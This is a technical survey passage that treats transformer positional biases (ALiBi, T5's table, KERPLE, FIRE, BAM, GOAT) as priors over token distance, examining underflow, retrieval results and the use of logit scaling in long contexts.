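In *Positional LSH*, Wolfson and Wagner (2026) make the picture of breaks precise by proving that ALiBi's exponentiated biases are an average over random block patterns. Each pattern cuts the text into blocks of equal length, with that length and the starting point chosen at random. Each token attends only within its own block, with no positional preference inside it, so the pattern has a 1 for two tokens that share a block and a 0 otherwise. If the block length follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1/m, two tokens at distance t share a block with probability exp(−mt), which is ALiBi's exponentiated bias at that distance.

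The average block length is 2/m, which is 4 tokens for the steepest head and 512 for the flattest. If breaks occurred at a steady rate, the gaps between them would average 1/m. But a query is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one, so the gap around a given query has the same gamma distribution as the blocks.

The implied prior is thus a mixture of flat priors over windows that end at the query and begin at an uncertain point. Each window's weight is proportional to its probability times the number of visible tokens it holds. If we instead drew a window by its probability alone and then picked one of its tokens at random, short windows would count for more, and with a slope of 1/2 the current token would get 0.61 instead of 0.39. Weighting by size makes sense if every token in a window has the same small chance of being useful, since a longer window is then more likely to contain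 a useful token.

Wolfson and Wagner use the result to speed up attention. They sample block patterns and use their average in place of the exponentials, so computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. With 1,000 patterns and a slope of 1/2, their bound implies that, with 99% probability, no block is longer than 74 tokens, so any token further back than that has a prior of exactly zero.

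Their guarantee for the head's output also depends on how well the content agrees with the prior. The measure of agreement is the average of exp(−mt) under the weights that the content alone would give, and the sampling error must stay below this average. In the three-token example, the average is 0.23. If the content put nearly all its weight on a token 100 positions back, the average in the steepest head would be close to exp(−50), and no practical number of patterns would make the error small enough. The approximation is therefore least reliable when the content strongly contradicts the prior.

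### Priors that underflow to zero

Standard implementations of ALiBi also produce unintended exact zeros. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the limited range of computer arithmetic. Many models use bf16, a 16-bit number format in which the exponential of anything below about −92.2 is zero. In the 32-bit format fp32, the threshold is about −103.3. ALiBi's bias falls without limit as distance grows, so every head crosses the threshold in a long enough text. Schröder and colleagues call the distance at which this happens the head's blindness distance.

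Assuming content scores of zero, Schröder and colleagues put this distance at 124 tokens for the steepest head of a 16-head layer and 22,358 for the flattest. These figures use a limit of −87.3, where numbers begin to lose precision. The threshold for zero itself would give 131 and 23,601. For a query with 2,048 tokens of context, they calculate that 36.6% of the layer's weights vanish. In a text of that length, 88.3% of all token pairs are too far apart to interact in the steepest head. They then measured the share of vanished weights in three pretrained models, BLOOM, Falcon-RW and MPT, and found curves very similar to the calculated one.

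The geometric prior is mathematically positive at every distance, so enough evidence can always overcome it. In floating-point arithmetic, however, a small enough weight rounds to zero. Softmax code usually subtracts the highest logit from all the others before taking exponentials, so a token's weight becomes zero if its logit, which is its content score plus the bias, is more than 92.2 nats below the highest. In a head of slope 1/2, a token 1,000 positions back therefore needs a content score 408 nats above the current token's to get any weight at all, and 500 nats above to get equal weight. If the model keeps content scores between −50 and 50, the largest possible difference is 100 nats, so every token more than 384 positions back has a weight of zero whatever it contains, as if it were causally masked.

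Rounding these weights to zero has a negligible effect on the head's output and on the weights of the remaining tokens. A weight just above the threshold is about 10⁻⁴⁰, and even thousands of such weights add up to less than 10⁻³⁶. If a model with ALiBi fails to find distant information, the steepness of its prior is therefore a more likely cause than the rounding.

### Four remedies and what they changed

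Schröder and colleagues tested four ways to prevent underflow:

- Clamping stops the bias from falling below −87, so the prior is flat beyond 174 tokens in a head of slope 1/2.
- Respaced slopes spread the blindness distances over a chosen range of context lengths.
- Log distances replace t with log(t + 1), which turns the exponential prior into a power law.
- Soft capping keeps the content scores between −50 and 50, so it limits the evidence and leaves the prior as it is.

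They trained models of 148 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of web text, with a context of 2,048 tokens and three random seeds per setting, and tested retrieval at distances of up to 4,096 tokens. In the passkey test, the prompt contains a password twice, followed by repetitive filler and a request for the password. In the needle test, the password appears once in the middle of a real document. The scores below are areas under the accuracy curve (maximum 1) inside and outside the training length. The "safe" setting raises the blindness distances of all heads to between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

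| Setting | Passkey, inside | Passkey, outside | Needle, inside | Needle, outside | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 2.846 |
| Safe slopes | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 2.876 |
| Clamping | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 2.847 |
| Respaced slopes | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 2.846 |
| Log distances | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 2.883 |
| Soft capping | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 2.847 |

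Clamping is the cleanest test of underflow because it changes only the weights that would otherwise vanish or nearly vanish. It improved none of the retrieval scores, and its differences from plain ALiBi are within the variation between seeds. Log distances raised the passkey score beyond the training length from 0.08 to 0.77, but they weaken the prior at every distance. At 3,000 tokens, they reduce the penalty in the steepest head of these models from about 2,100 nats to 5.7, which is less than the 11.7 nats in plain ALiBi's flattest head.

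Schröder and colleagues highlight the combination of clamping and log distances, which scored 0.79. The clamp can't have contributed, because a logarithmic bias with these slopes never falls below −6 within 4,096 tokens, far above the clamp at −87. The safe slopes prevent underflow within the training length, but at 3,000 tokens even the flattest head has a penalty of more than 60 nats, and the model rarely found a needle there. Schröder and colleagues conclude that avoiding blindness is not enough, and suggest that ALiBi's flattest heads do much of the retrieval.

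No remedy beat plain ALiBi on the needle test. One possible reason is that a nearly flat prior leaves more tokens competing for attention. If 2,000 other tokens have equal logits, the correct token's logit must be 7.6 nats higher to get half the weight, and a real document contains more plausible alternatives than repeated filler does. Schröder and colleagues also point out that the passkey has the advantage of appearing twice.

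On standard benchmarks of common sense, question answering and language, the settings differed by only 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Many of these benchmarks use short questions. COPA, for example, gives a premise and asks which of two alternatives is more plausible, so the useful words are well within the reach of most heads. A head can also get distant information indirectly, by reading from a nearby token that gathered it in an earlier layer. In a 30-layer model, a window of 124 tokens per layer allows a reach of about 3,700 tokens in principle, though some information is likely to be lost along the way. In the three pretrained models, perplexity rose sharply once inputs reached about 1.5 times the training length, with no apparent link to the share of vanished weights.

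Schröder and colleagues suspect that underflow does more harm during training than at inference, but they leave this hypothesis to future work. The effect of a token's content score on the head's output is proportional to the token's weight, so a weight of exactly zero gives training no signal to raise the score, while a small positive weight still gives some. Their clamped models kept small positive weights throughout training, and retrieval did not improve. This is a weak test of the hypothesis, because a signal scaled by 10⁻³⁸ is hardly stronger than none. For queries and keys of the typical length computed above, content scores differ by at most 22.6 nats, so the clamp would have to be above −22.6, rather than at −87, for a distant token to match the current token's weight.

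## Distance biases whose shape is learned

ALiBi fixes the shape and steepness of each head's prior before training. In T5, KERPLE, FIRE, BAM and GOAT, some or all of the prior's shape and steepness is learned. Each method still adds its bias to the content score and so implies a prior, but training can shift that prior towards the distances where useful tokens are. The shapes that each formula allows limit how far the prior can shift.

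### T5's table and its flat tail

T5, a language model that Google released in 2019, looks up its distance biases in a table, for which each head learns 32 numbers. *KERPLE* (Chi et al., 2022) describes how T5's code assigns distances to these numbers. Distances 0 to 15 have one number each, and the other 16 numbers cover ranges that widen with distance. The last number applies to every distance from 113 upwards.

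The implied prior is a histogram whose bars can have any height, so a head can favour the previous token and tokens 20 places back without favouring those in between. But all tokens beyond distance 112 have the same prior probability, so their share of the total grows as the text gets longer. Suppose the bias for distances beyond 112 is 5 nats below the others, which are all equal. With 512 visible tokens, those beyond distance 112 have 2% of the total prior probability. With the same biases and 16,384 visible tokens, they have 49%.

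### Logarithms and power laws

Chi and colleagues replace the table with a formula that has two learned numbers per head. Their models have 12 heads and use the same biases in every layer, so they need 24 numbers instead of T5's 384. They take their formulas from conditionally positive definite kernels, a family of functions that generalise distance. Adding a large enough constant to such a function makes it behave like an inner product, like the query-key product, and the softmax cancels the constant.

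Their more successful formula is logarithmic. For a token at distance t from the query, the bias and its exponential are

b(t) = −a log(1 + ct)

exp(b(t)) = (1 + ct)⁻ᵃ

The implied prior is therefore a power law. At long range, doubling the distance divides the prior by 2ᵃ, whereas ALiBi divides it by a fixed factor at every step. With a = c = 1, a token 1,000 positions back has a penalty of 6.9 nats, compared with 500 in ALiBi's steepest head. KERPLE divides both the dot product and the bias by √d, so the exponent a is the learned number divided by √d. In a head with 64 components, a learned value of 8 gives an exponent of 1.

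A power law has a falling hazard, as most prose and code seem to need. The hazard is the chance that the next token back is the source if none of the nearer ones was. With a = 2 and c = 1, it is about 9% at distance 10 and 0.2% at distance 500. The random-break interpretation of ALiBi gives the same prior if the break rate varies. Averaging ALiBi's exponentials exp(−mt) over slopes m from a gamma distribution with shape a and scale c gives exactly (1 + ct)⁻ᵃ. A logarithmic bias suits text in which some passages have frequent breaks and others have few.

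Litman and Guo prove that ALiBi's exponential prior has the highest entropy of all priors with the same average distance, so it adds the least information beyond that average. If we instead fix the average of log(1 + ct), where t is the distance, the same argument shows that the power-law prior has the highest entropy.

KERPLE's other formula is b(t) = −a tᵖ, where 0 < p ≤ 2. It gives ALiBi's prior when p = 1 and half of a bell curve when p = 2. When p is below 1, the prior is a stretched exponential, which eventually falls more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power law.

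Chi and colleagues trained models of 162 million parameters on segments of 512 tokens, with five random seeds per scheme. The table lists the models' perplexities on web text.

| Test length | KERPLE, logarithmic | KERPLE, power | ALiBi | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| 2,048 | 21.6 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
| 8,192 | 21.3 | 21.6 | 22.3 | 25.5 |
| 16,384 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 22.5 | 31.4 |

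T5's table performs slightly better than the other three at the training length but clearly worse at 16,384 tokens. Its growing tail is a plausible cause, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. On computer code and scientific papers, T5 is again slightly ahead at the training length and last at the longest length.

Chi and colleagues also tested the logarithmic model on code with its attention limited to the last 512 tokens, to find out whether it uses more distant ones. The unlimited model did better, and its perplexity kept falling up to position 4,096, so it does use distant tokens. ALiBi did worse than the limited model at almost every position. These results are consistent with the bias curves. Several logarithmic heads had become nearly flat, while the biases in ALiBi and the power form fell quickly to large negative values as distance grew.

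### What happens to a prior when the context grows

A prior over an unlimited context exists only if the exponentiated biases have a finite sum. The sum is finite for ALiBi and for KERPLE's power form with any positive p. KERPLE's logarithmic form gives a power law, which has a finite sum only if its exponent is above 1, and the learned exponent can fall on either side of that limit. The sum is infinite for a uniform prior and for T5's table, because infinitely many tokens share the same positive value.

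If the sum is finite, the nearest tokens keep a nearly fixed share of the prior as the text grows. If it is infinite, the share of any fixed stretch of text shrinks toward zero. The table lists how much evidence a token needs to get half the attention weight, measured by how far its content score must exceed those of all the other visible tokens, which we assume are equal. The stretched exponential has p = 0.5 and a penalty of one nat at distance 100.

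| Prior | Finite sum? | Current token, 1,000 visible | Current token, 100,000 visible | Farthest token, 1,000 visible | Farthest token, 100,000 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No | 6.9 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| Power law, a = 0.5 | No | 4.1 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 |
| Power law, a = 2 | Yes | −0.4 | −0.4 | 14.3 | 23.5 |
| Stretched exponential | Yes | 5.1 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 36.9 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/256 | Yes | 5.5 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 396.2 |

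If the exponentiated biases have a finite sum over all distances, additional text barely affects the current token, but the farthest token needs a lead in content score that grows with its distance, and grows fastest under ALiBi. If the sum is infinite, the farthest token's required lead grows only with the logarithm of the context length, but nearby tokens need a growing lead too. When the prior decays as a power of distance with exponent 0.5, the farthest token needs a lead less than one nat larger than under a uniform prior, and the current token needs one about five nats smaller at 100,000 tokens.

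Next-token prediction relies heavily on nearby words, and a model whose heads all have infinite sums may give those words too little attention in a long text. If all the sums are finite, the model may give too little attention to distant words instead. A model with both kinds of head can avoid both problems, which is an argument for letting each head learn its own shape.

### A prior that stretches with the text

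Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*, proposed FIRE, which measures distance relative to the amount of text available. For a query at position i, the bias is

b(t) = f( log(1 + ct) / log(1 + c·max(L, i)) )

Here f is a neural network with 32 hidden units, and training also sets c and the threshold L. The input to f always lies between 0 and 1, even in texts much longer than those in training. When the query's position is below L, the denominator is constant, so the bias depends only on distance. Li and colleagues added the threshold because dividing by the query's position slightly hurt results on short texts.

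If f(x) = −sx, the implied prior is a power law with exponent s / log(1 + ci), so it flattens as the text grows. With s = 9 and c = 1, the exponent falls from 1.18 at position 2,048 to 1.00 at position 8,192, while the oldest token's penalty stays close to 9 nats. More generally, f has a minimum on [0, 1], so no token's penalty can exceed a fixed limit, and the sum of the exponentials grows without bound. Because of the logarithm, the older half of the context at position 8,192 occupies only the last 8% of f's input range.

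Li and colleagues prove that FIRE can exactly reproduce the biases of T5, ALiBi and KERPLE up to any chosen length. They trained models with 125 million parameters on 2,048-token segments of web text. At 8,192 tokens, FIRE had a perplexity of 21.24, compared with 23.52 for KERPLE, the best of the other schemes they tested.

They then fine-tuned these models at 8,192 tokens on SCROLLS, a set of seven long-document tasks. FIRE averaged 25.6 points, T5's table and KERPLE 24.1 each, and ALiBi 15.1. A model with no positional term, and hence a uniform prior, scored 22.6. ALiBi's exponential prior was therefore worse on these documents than no preference for distance. On shorter tasks of up to 1,024 tokens, ALiBi and the model without a positional term scored only slightly below the rest.

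For the 128th token of a text, FIRE learned some biases that favour nearby tokens and others, which Li and colleagues call anti-local, that favour distant ones. KERPLE cannot learn anti-local biases because its bias never rises with distance.

### Exponents below zero

BAM, the scheme of Bianchessi and colleagues, uses a generalised Gaussian prior. With its centre at the query, the bias is

b(t) = −(t/α)ᵝ

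where α is a scale, measured in tokens, and β is an exponent. For β between 0 and 2, this is KERPLE's power form, with p = β and a = α⁻ᵝ. BAM adds a centre that can move away from the query, exponents above 2 and, most importantly, exponents below zero. It also learns separate values for each head in every layer, while KERPLE shares them across layers.

A negative exponent gives distant tokens higher priors than nearby ones. With α = 100 and β = −0.5, the bias is −10 at distance 1, −1 at distance 100 and −0.1 at distance 10,000. The penalty approaches zero as distance grows, so distant tokens have nearly equal priors. Bianchessi and colleagues note that a generalised Gaussian requires a positive exponent. With a negative one, the unnormalised weights have an infinite sum over an unlimited context, as they do for a uniform prior, but they can be normalised into a valid distribution over any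 finite context.

They prove that the attention weight goes to zero as distance approaches zero, and conclude that such a head ignores local context. But distances are whole numbers, so the limit applies only to the query's own token. α determines how much of the other local context the head suppresses, because the penalty at a distance of α tokens is always one nat.

Their other theorem states that a token's weight does not go to zero as its distance grows indefinitely. The proof takes the limit of the bias, which is zero, and concludes that the weights become those of a head without a bias. But the softmax divides by a sum over all tokens in the context, and a token at distance t shares the context with at least t others. If content scores stay within a fixed range, that sum grows in proportion to the context length, and every weight shrinks to zero. For example, a token that scores 6.9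 nats above otherwise equal tokens gets half the weight when there are 1,000 of them, but only 1% when there are 100,000.

A weaker claim still holds after normalisation. Under a negative exponent, distance stops counting against a token once it is far away, and the distant tokens together receive nearly all of the prior. The evidence one of them needs to receive substantial attention grows only with the logarithm of the context length. Scalable Softmax, which multiplies the logits by a learned factor times that logarithm, can supply this increase. Bianchessi and colleagues combine it with BAM in most of their experiments.

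### Retrieval far beyond the training length

Bianchessi and colleagues trained their main models, which have 120 million parameters, on web text in contexts of 512 tokens. BAM adds 384 learned parameters, two for each of the 16 heads in each of the 12 layers. To test retrieval, they hid a five-digit passkey in filler text at 20 evenly spaced depths and asked the model to repeat it. BAM with Scalable Softmax made no errors up to 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy was 0.8 at about 256,000 tokens, 500 times the training length, and 0.4 at 512,000.

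BAM and ALiBi have similar perplexity. On web text of up to 512 tokens, BAM scored 22.26 and ALiBi 22.18. On Wikipedia the difference was larger, 18.93 against 18.55. Both schemes also kept perplexity low up to 32,000 tokens, although ALiBi's passkey accuracy collapsed at much shorter lengths. Rotary embeddings restricted to a sliding window had about the same perplexity, which confirms that a model can score well on this measure while failing to use distant text.

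The ablations partly separate the effect of the prior from that of Scalable Softmax. With ordinary softmax, BAM still retrieved the passkey better than every other scheme, so its advantage doesn't depend on Scalable Softmax. Scalable Softmax improved retrieval for almost all schemes, but those with unsuitable priors still performed poorly. On the easiest task in RULER, a benchmark that includes similar retrieval tasks, ALiBi with Scalable Softmax fell from 0.96 at about 1,000 tokens to 0.16 at 4,000. The model with no positional term scored zero on all three tasks by 1,500 tokens. Bianchessi and colleagues ran the longest passkey tests, up to 512,000 tokens, with BAM and Scalable Softmax together, so those results can't be attributed to the prior alone.

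The failure of the model with no positional term also shows that a flat prior isn't enough. That model penalises no distance in any head, yet it retrieves worse than BAM, whose heads vary, with some concentrating on nearby text. One explanation is that local heads keep the model's representation of token order and its predictions stable in long texts, which lets the flatter heads attend to the rest, but none of the ablations tests this.

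BAM's range was shorter when the task was harder. On RULER's easiest task, which hides a number in repetitive filler, the small BAM model scored 0.88 at 12,000 tokens. On the next task, which hides the number in essays, it scored 0.88 at 3,000 tokens but 0.24 at 4,000, where rotary embeddings with Scalable Softmax scored 0.52. When the target was a long random identifier instead of a number, BAM's score fell from 0.84 at 1,000 tokens to 0.42 at 2,000. The paper claims that BAM beat every baseline on every RULER task, which is true at most of the lengths tested but not all. The baselines also don't include T5, KERPLE or FIRE, so the tests don't show how much BAM improves on earlier learned biases.

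Larger models extrapolated worse at first. At 51,000 tokens, where the small model still had perfect accuracy, a model with about 430 million parameters scored 0.5 and one with 1.1 billion scored 0.0. Bianchessi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training length. Another 256 training steps at 1,024 tokens raised both models' accuracy to 1.0 at 51,000 tokens, and the largest model then scored 0.7 at 512,000. All three models use the same family of priors, so a suitable family doesn't guarantee extrapolation. The rest of the network must also work at lengths it wasn't trained on.

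With that extra training, the 1.1-billion-parameter model kept a perfect score on RULER's easiest task up to about 32,000 tokens, while a rotary model of the same size dropped to 0.30 at 4,000. On the essay task, BAM scored 0.82 at 8,000 tokens and 0.02 at 32,000. The tasks with many similar targets were hard for both models even at 1,000 tokens, which suggests that those tasks tested the content scores more than the priors.

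### Which exponents training chose

After training, the heads fell into three clusters. One had positive exponents and behaved much like ALiBi. Another had exponents between −0.6 and 0, and a third, smaller cluster had exponents below −0.6. Bianchessi and colleagues found the same clusters in models trained on 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and in models of all three sizes.

The paper calls heads with negative exponents retrieval heads. In an example that supports the name, an 841-token prompt had 768 tokens of filler between the passkey and the final request to repeat it. A head with a negative exponent largely ignored the nearby text and attended to the passkey. A head with an exponent between 0 and 1 spread its attention over near and distant tokens, and one with an exponent near 1 attended almost entirely to nearby tokens.

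However, a negative exponent doesn't necessarily mean that a head has learned to favor distant text. The trained formula adds 0.00001 to the distance to avoid dividing by zero. With a scale of 1 and an exponent of −0.1, the biases at distances 0, 1, 100 and 10,000 are −3.16, −1, −0.63 and −0.40. The bias changes by 2.2 nats from the query's own token to the one before it, but by only 0.6 nats over the next 9,999 positions. A head could therefore learn a negative exponent just because it does better without attending to the query's own token, and this would also give it a weak preference for distant tokens. A larger scale suppresses more of the nearby text, so the exponent alone doesn't determine what a head prefers.

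Bianchessi and colleagues got the best retrieval when every head's exponent β started at zero, which makes the prior uniform, and the worst when heads started with ALiBi's biases. When β is near zero, tᵝ is approximately 1 + β log t, so small changes to β turn the uniform prior into a power law that falls with distance if β is positive and rises if β is negative. A head that starts at ALiBi's exponent of 1 must pass through progressively weaker recency biases to reach the negative range.

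Making the centre of the prior learnable worsened extrapolation to longer texts, although the model still retrieved better than models using the other schemes. A more flexible prior can therefore fit short texts but fail on long ones.

### Waves plus a value for each position

GOAT, from Litman and Guo, builds the bias from waves. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the log prior is, up to a constant,

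K(i, j) = Σ [A cos(ω(i − j)) + B sin(ω(i − j))] + u(j)

The sum runs over a few fixed frequencies ω, each with its own learned A and B. The term u(j) gives each key position a value that is the same for all queries. It contains a learned linear slope, the output of a small neural network and an optional extra value for the first token. This lets a head attend to the start of the text by default. Sandwich, an earlier scheme that Li and colleagues describe, also sums cosines of distance, but with fixed and equal weights.

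The waves can be written as a dot product of position features, so GOAT can use standard fast attention code without storing a bias for every pair of tokens. Litman and Guo prove that if a distance bias is a dot product of fixed-size vectors and stays bounded at all distances, it must be a finite sum of waves. They require the bound so that the prior cannot overwhelm the content in long texts. But the exponential of a bounded bias never falls below some positive number, so its sum over an unlimited context is infinite. The bound therefore rules out every distance prior with a finite sum, including ALiBi's, and GOAT needs the linear part of u(j) to produce such priors. A slope of λ per key position equals a penalty of λ per token of distance plus a constant for each query, which softmax cancels, so it reproduces ALiBi exactly.

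Litman and Guo tested the method on a toy task with a known answer. They trained a small model on sequences in which each token copied the first token, copied the previous one or was random. The model recovered the main structure of the true prior, with u(j) peaking at the first token and the waves peaking one step behind the query. But the shape of the formula also made the waves repeat at regular intervals, so the prior favoured some positions further back that were never useful, and the content scores had to correct for them.

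On web text, GOAT models with 125 million parameters had a perplexity 1.55 points lower than ALiBi's at the training length of 2,048 tokens. Litman and Guo used two frequencies in that experiment, with periods of about 6.3 and 62,800 tokens. Within 2,048 tokens the slower wave is almost a straight line, so the distance part of the prior is roughly a slight slope plus a wave that repeats about every 6.3 tokens. Raising the number of frequencies from two to eight lowered perplexity from 35.5 to 35.2 at 2,048 tokens and from 38.6 to 35.2 at 8,192.

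They also compared GOAT with rotary embeddings in models of 1.23 billion parameters, again trained on 2,048 tokens:

| Test length | GOAT | Rotary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20.75 | 20.82 |
| 4,000 | 21.04 | 28.53 |
| 8,000 | 22.69 | 89.45 |
| 16,000 | 24.77 | 417.43 |

GOAT avoids the collapse of the rotary model, but its perplexity still rises by about a fifth, whereas KERPLE's perplexity fell on longer segments in the smaller test above. In retrieval tests, models trained on up to 1,024 tokens had to repeat an eight-digit passkey that appeared once. Litman and Guo report that GOAT was near-perfect far beyond the training length, while rotary, interpolated rotary and sinusoidal encodings, none of which is a learned distance bias, degraded sharply.

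The waves in the large model were mostly weak. Their total amplitude averaged 1.09 per head and exceeded 1 in 287 of 704 heads. If this amplitude is the sum of the waves' heights, the average head's waves can change the prior by at most about 2.2 nats from peak to trough, a factor of about 9 in the odds. The waves were strongest in the first layer, where the amplitude averaged 2.04, compared with 0.70 in the last layer. The two middle frequencies, whose periods are about 135 and 2,900 tokens, held 76% of the energy.

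Litman and Guo describe 662 of the heads as mostly directional because their sine coefficients outweigh their cosine coefficients. In a causal model, every visible token lies on the same side of the query, so the balance between sine and cosine determines where each wave peaks, not which direction the head prefers. At the median ratio of 1.84, a wave with a period of 135 tokens peaks about 23 tokens back if both coefficients are positive. If the sine coefficient is negative and the cosine coefficient is positive, the prior starts falling at the query.

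The learned u(j) of the 125-million-parameter model had a sharp peak at the first token and rose near position 2,000, which Litman and Guo interpret as local recency. But a rise confined to the end of the training window favours recent tokens only for queries in that region, whereas a steady slope in u(j) does so for every query. For a query at position 4,000, the rise would favour tokens about 2,000 places back.

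### Learned from the data, or easy to learn?

Training adjusts the biases, together with all the other parameters, to improve next-token prediction. It does not count how often useful tokens occur at each distance, so a learned prior can reflect the bias formula, the starting values and whatever the rest of the network can compensate for, as well as the text.

Quite different priors can predict almost equally well, so next-token prediction provides only weak evidence about which prior is right. With zero, random and ALiBi-like starting values, GOAT's perplexities at the training length were 35.52, 35.54 and 35.56. The perplexities of BAM and ALiBi differed by less than 0.1 on web text, even though many of BAM's heads, unlike ALiBi's, were biased toward distant tokens. Making all of FIRE's layers share the same biases raised its log perplexity at 8,192 tokens only from 3.06 to 3.10.

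Training provides no evidence about how useful tokens are at distances beyond the training length. A model trained on 512 tokens never compares a query with a key more than 511 places back, so BAM's prior at 256,000 tokens comes entirely from its formula, with parameters fitted to distances of at most 511. The passkey results show that a model with this prior can still attend to a very distant token when the evidence for it is strong. They don't measure how often useful tokens occur that far back, because the experimenters chose where to put the passkey.

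Some evidence suggests that the learned shapes reflect the text. BAM's clusters recur across training lengths and model sizes, so they are unlikely to be accidents of single runs. But all of those models learned from the same web corpus with the same formula, so the clusters could still come from the optimiser. The SCROLLS results are more informative about distance, since a uniform prior beat ALiBi's by more than seven points on long-document tasks. Those scores rule out a steep exponential for such tasks, but they don't show which of the gentler shapes is best.

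A better test would vary the positions of the useful tokens and check whether the learned prior changes to match. GOAT's copying task comes closest, because the right positions were known in advance, but it used only one arrangement. One could train BAM on sequences in which tokens are copied from distances drawn from a known distribution, first a power law and then an exponential, and compare the learned exponents. If the exponents changed with the distribution regardless of their starting values, they would be evidence about the data. If they stayed near their starting values while the content scores adapted, they would mainly reflect what was easy to learn.

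## How bias and evidence trade off within a head and across heads

The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare the weights of two tokens, j and k:

log [w(j) / w(k)] = [s(j) − s(k)] + [b(j) − b(k)]

The first difference is the evidence from the content, and the second is the prior log-odds. No other token affects the sum. If the two differences have opposite signs, the one with the larger magnitude determines which token gets more weight.

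The slope of an ALiBi head determines how large a difference in content scores is needed to overcome the positional bias. For two tokens at distances 10 and 110 from the query, a slope of 1/256 gives the nearer token a bias advantage of 0.39 nats. With equal content scores, the nearer token gets 0.60 of their combined weight, but a content lead of 1 nat gives the farther token 0.65, so the bias matters mainly when content scores are close. With a slope of 1/32, the bias advantage is 3.1 nats, and the same content lead leaves the farther token with 0.11. With a slope of 1/2, the advantage is 50 nats, more than any ordinary content lead can overcome, so the head favors the nearer token almost regardless of content.

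### One target among many candidates

A target that beats every rival in pairwise comparison can still get little weight if there are thousands of rivals. Suppose a target at distance T leads all the other visible tokens by Δ nats of content score, and those tokens are equally unpromising. The target gets half the weight when the evidence exactly cancels the prior odds against it:

Δ = log [(1 − P(T)) / P(T)]

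Here P(T) is the target's implied prior. Under a uniform prior over n tokens, P(T) is 1/n and the required lead is about log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for 1,000,000. Under an exponential prior with slope m, P(T) in a long text is (1 − e⁻ᵐ)e⁻ᵐᵀ. If this is small, the required lead is

Δ ≈ mT + log [1 / (1 − e⁻ᵐ)]

The formula for the required lead doesn't include the length of the text, because the exponentiated biases have a finite sum. With a slope of 1/256 and a distance of 1,000, the distance penalty is 3.91 nats and the log of the sum is 5.55, or about 9.5 nats in all. For this target, the uniform prior requires less evidence than the exponential prior in texts of up to about 12,700 tokens and more in longer ones. In a text of 1,000,000 tokens, the exponential prior lowers the required lead for targets within about 2,100 tokens of the query and raises it for all the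 others.

No prior can lower the required lead for every token, because its probabilities must sum to one. But a calibrated prior minimises the average of −log P(T), which is nearly the same as the average required lead when every P(T) is small. If source tokens follow the geometric distribution with slope 1/256, the average of −log P(T) is 6.5 nats under the matching prior and 13.8 nats under a uniform prior over 1,000,000 tokens.

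### Temperature on the whole logit or on the evidence alone

Dividing a head's whole logit by a temperature τ before the softmax raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/τ but keeps the tokens in the same order by weight. It also raises the implied prior to that power and renormalises it, so an ALiBi slope m becomes m/τ and a power law's exponent a becomes a/τ.

Dividing only the content score by τ changes the weight of the evidence but not the implied prior. Offsetting a bias gap of one nat then takes τ units of content score, so the tokens' ranking can change. The table applies both operations to the earlier example, which has tokens at distances 0, 1 and 4, content scores of 0, 1 and 3, and a slope of 1/2.

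| Change | Implied prior | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 |
| Whole logit doubled | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| Content score doubled | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.07, 0.91 |
| Whole logit halved | 0.47, 0.36, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.33, 0.42 |
| Content score halved | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.23 |

Halving the content scores moves the distant token from first place to last. At very high temperatures, the weights approach a uniform distribution if the temperature applies to the whole logit, but they approach the prior if it applies only to the content scores.

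Standard attention code divides the entire dot product by the temperature √d. Litman and Guo first multiply the positional part of the query by √d, so the division leaves GOAT's log prior unchanged. Without this step, a log prior of −4 nats in a head of dimension 64 would enter the softmax as −0.5.

### Scaling the logits by log n

Under a uniform prior, a token needs a logit lead of log n, which suggests making the logits grow with log n. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) used this scaling to build a transformer that recognises whether a string of any length starts with a 1. In machine translation, the scaling helped significantly when training used sentences of up to 20 tokens and testing used longer ones, but it made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same lengths.

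In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) trained a 162-million-parameter model with a separate learned logit multiplier for each context length up to 1,024, shared by all heads. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic function of context length. Scalable Softmax therefore gives each head one learned number, s, and multiplies that head's logits by s log n in a context of n tokens. With one target among equal distractors, the target then gets half the weight when its logit before scaling exceeds theirs by about 1/s, for any n.

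This result assumes that the prior is uniform. If the logit contains an ALiBi bias, Scalable Softmax turns the slope m into m·s·log n, so the prior narrows as the text grows. With s = 0.168, the multiplier s·log n averages one over texts of up to 1,024 tokens but reaches 2.32 at 1,000,000 tokens. At that length, the prior of a head with slope 1/256 halves every 76 tokens of distance instead of every 177. The exponent of a power-law prior rises from 0.5 to 1.16, so its unnormalized weights have a finite sum over all distances.

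Nakanishi's definition scales the whole logit, while the suggested implementation multiplies the query vector. The two agree in the models Nakanishi tested because rotary embeddings put position inside the query-key product. They differ with an additive bias because multiplying the query scales the content score but not the bias. The table shows how large a lead in unscaled content score a target token needs to get half the attention weight in a text of 1,000,000 tokens.

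| Prior | Scaling | Target at 1,000 | Target at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Uniform | s log n | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Slope 1/256 | None | 9.5 | 44.6 |
| Slope 1/256 | s log n on the whole logit | 5.9 | 41.1 |
| Slope 1/256 | s log n on the content only | 4.1 | 19.2 |

Scaling the whole logit multiplies the distance penalty along with the evidence, so the required lead still includes the term mT. Scaling only the content divides that term by s log n, so evidence gradually outweighs the prior as texts get longer.

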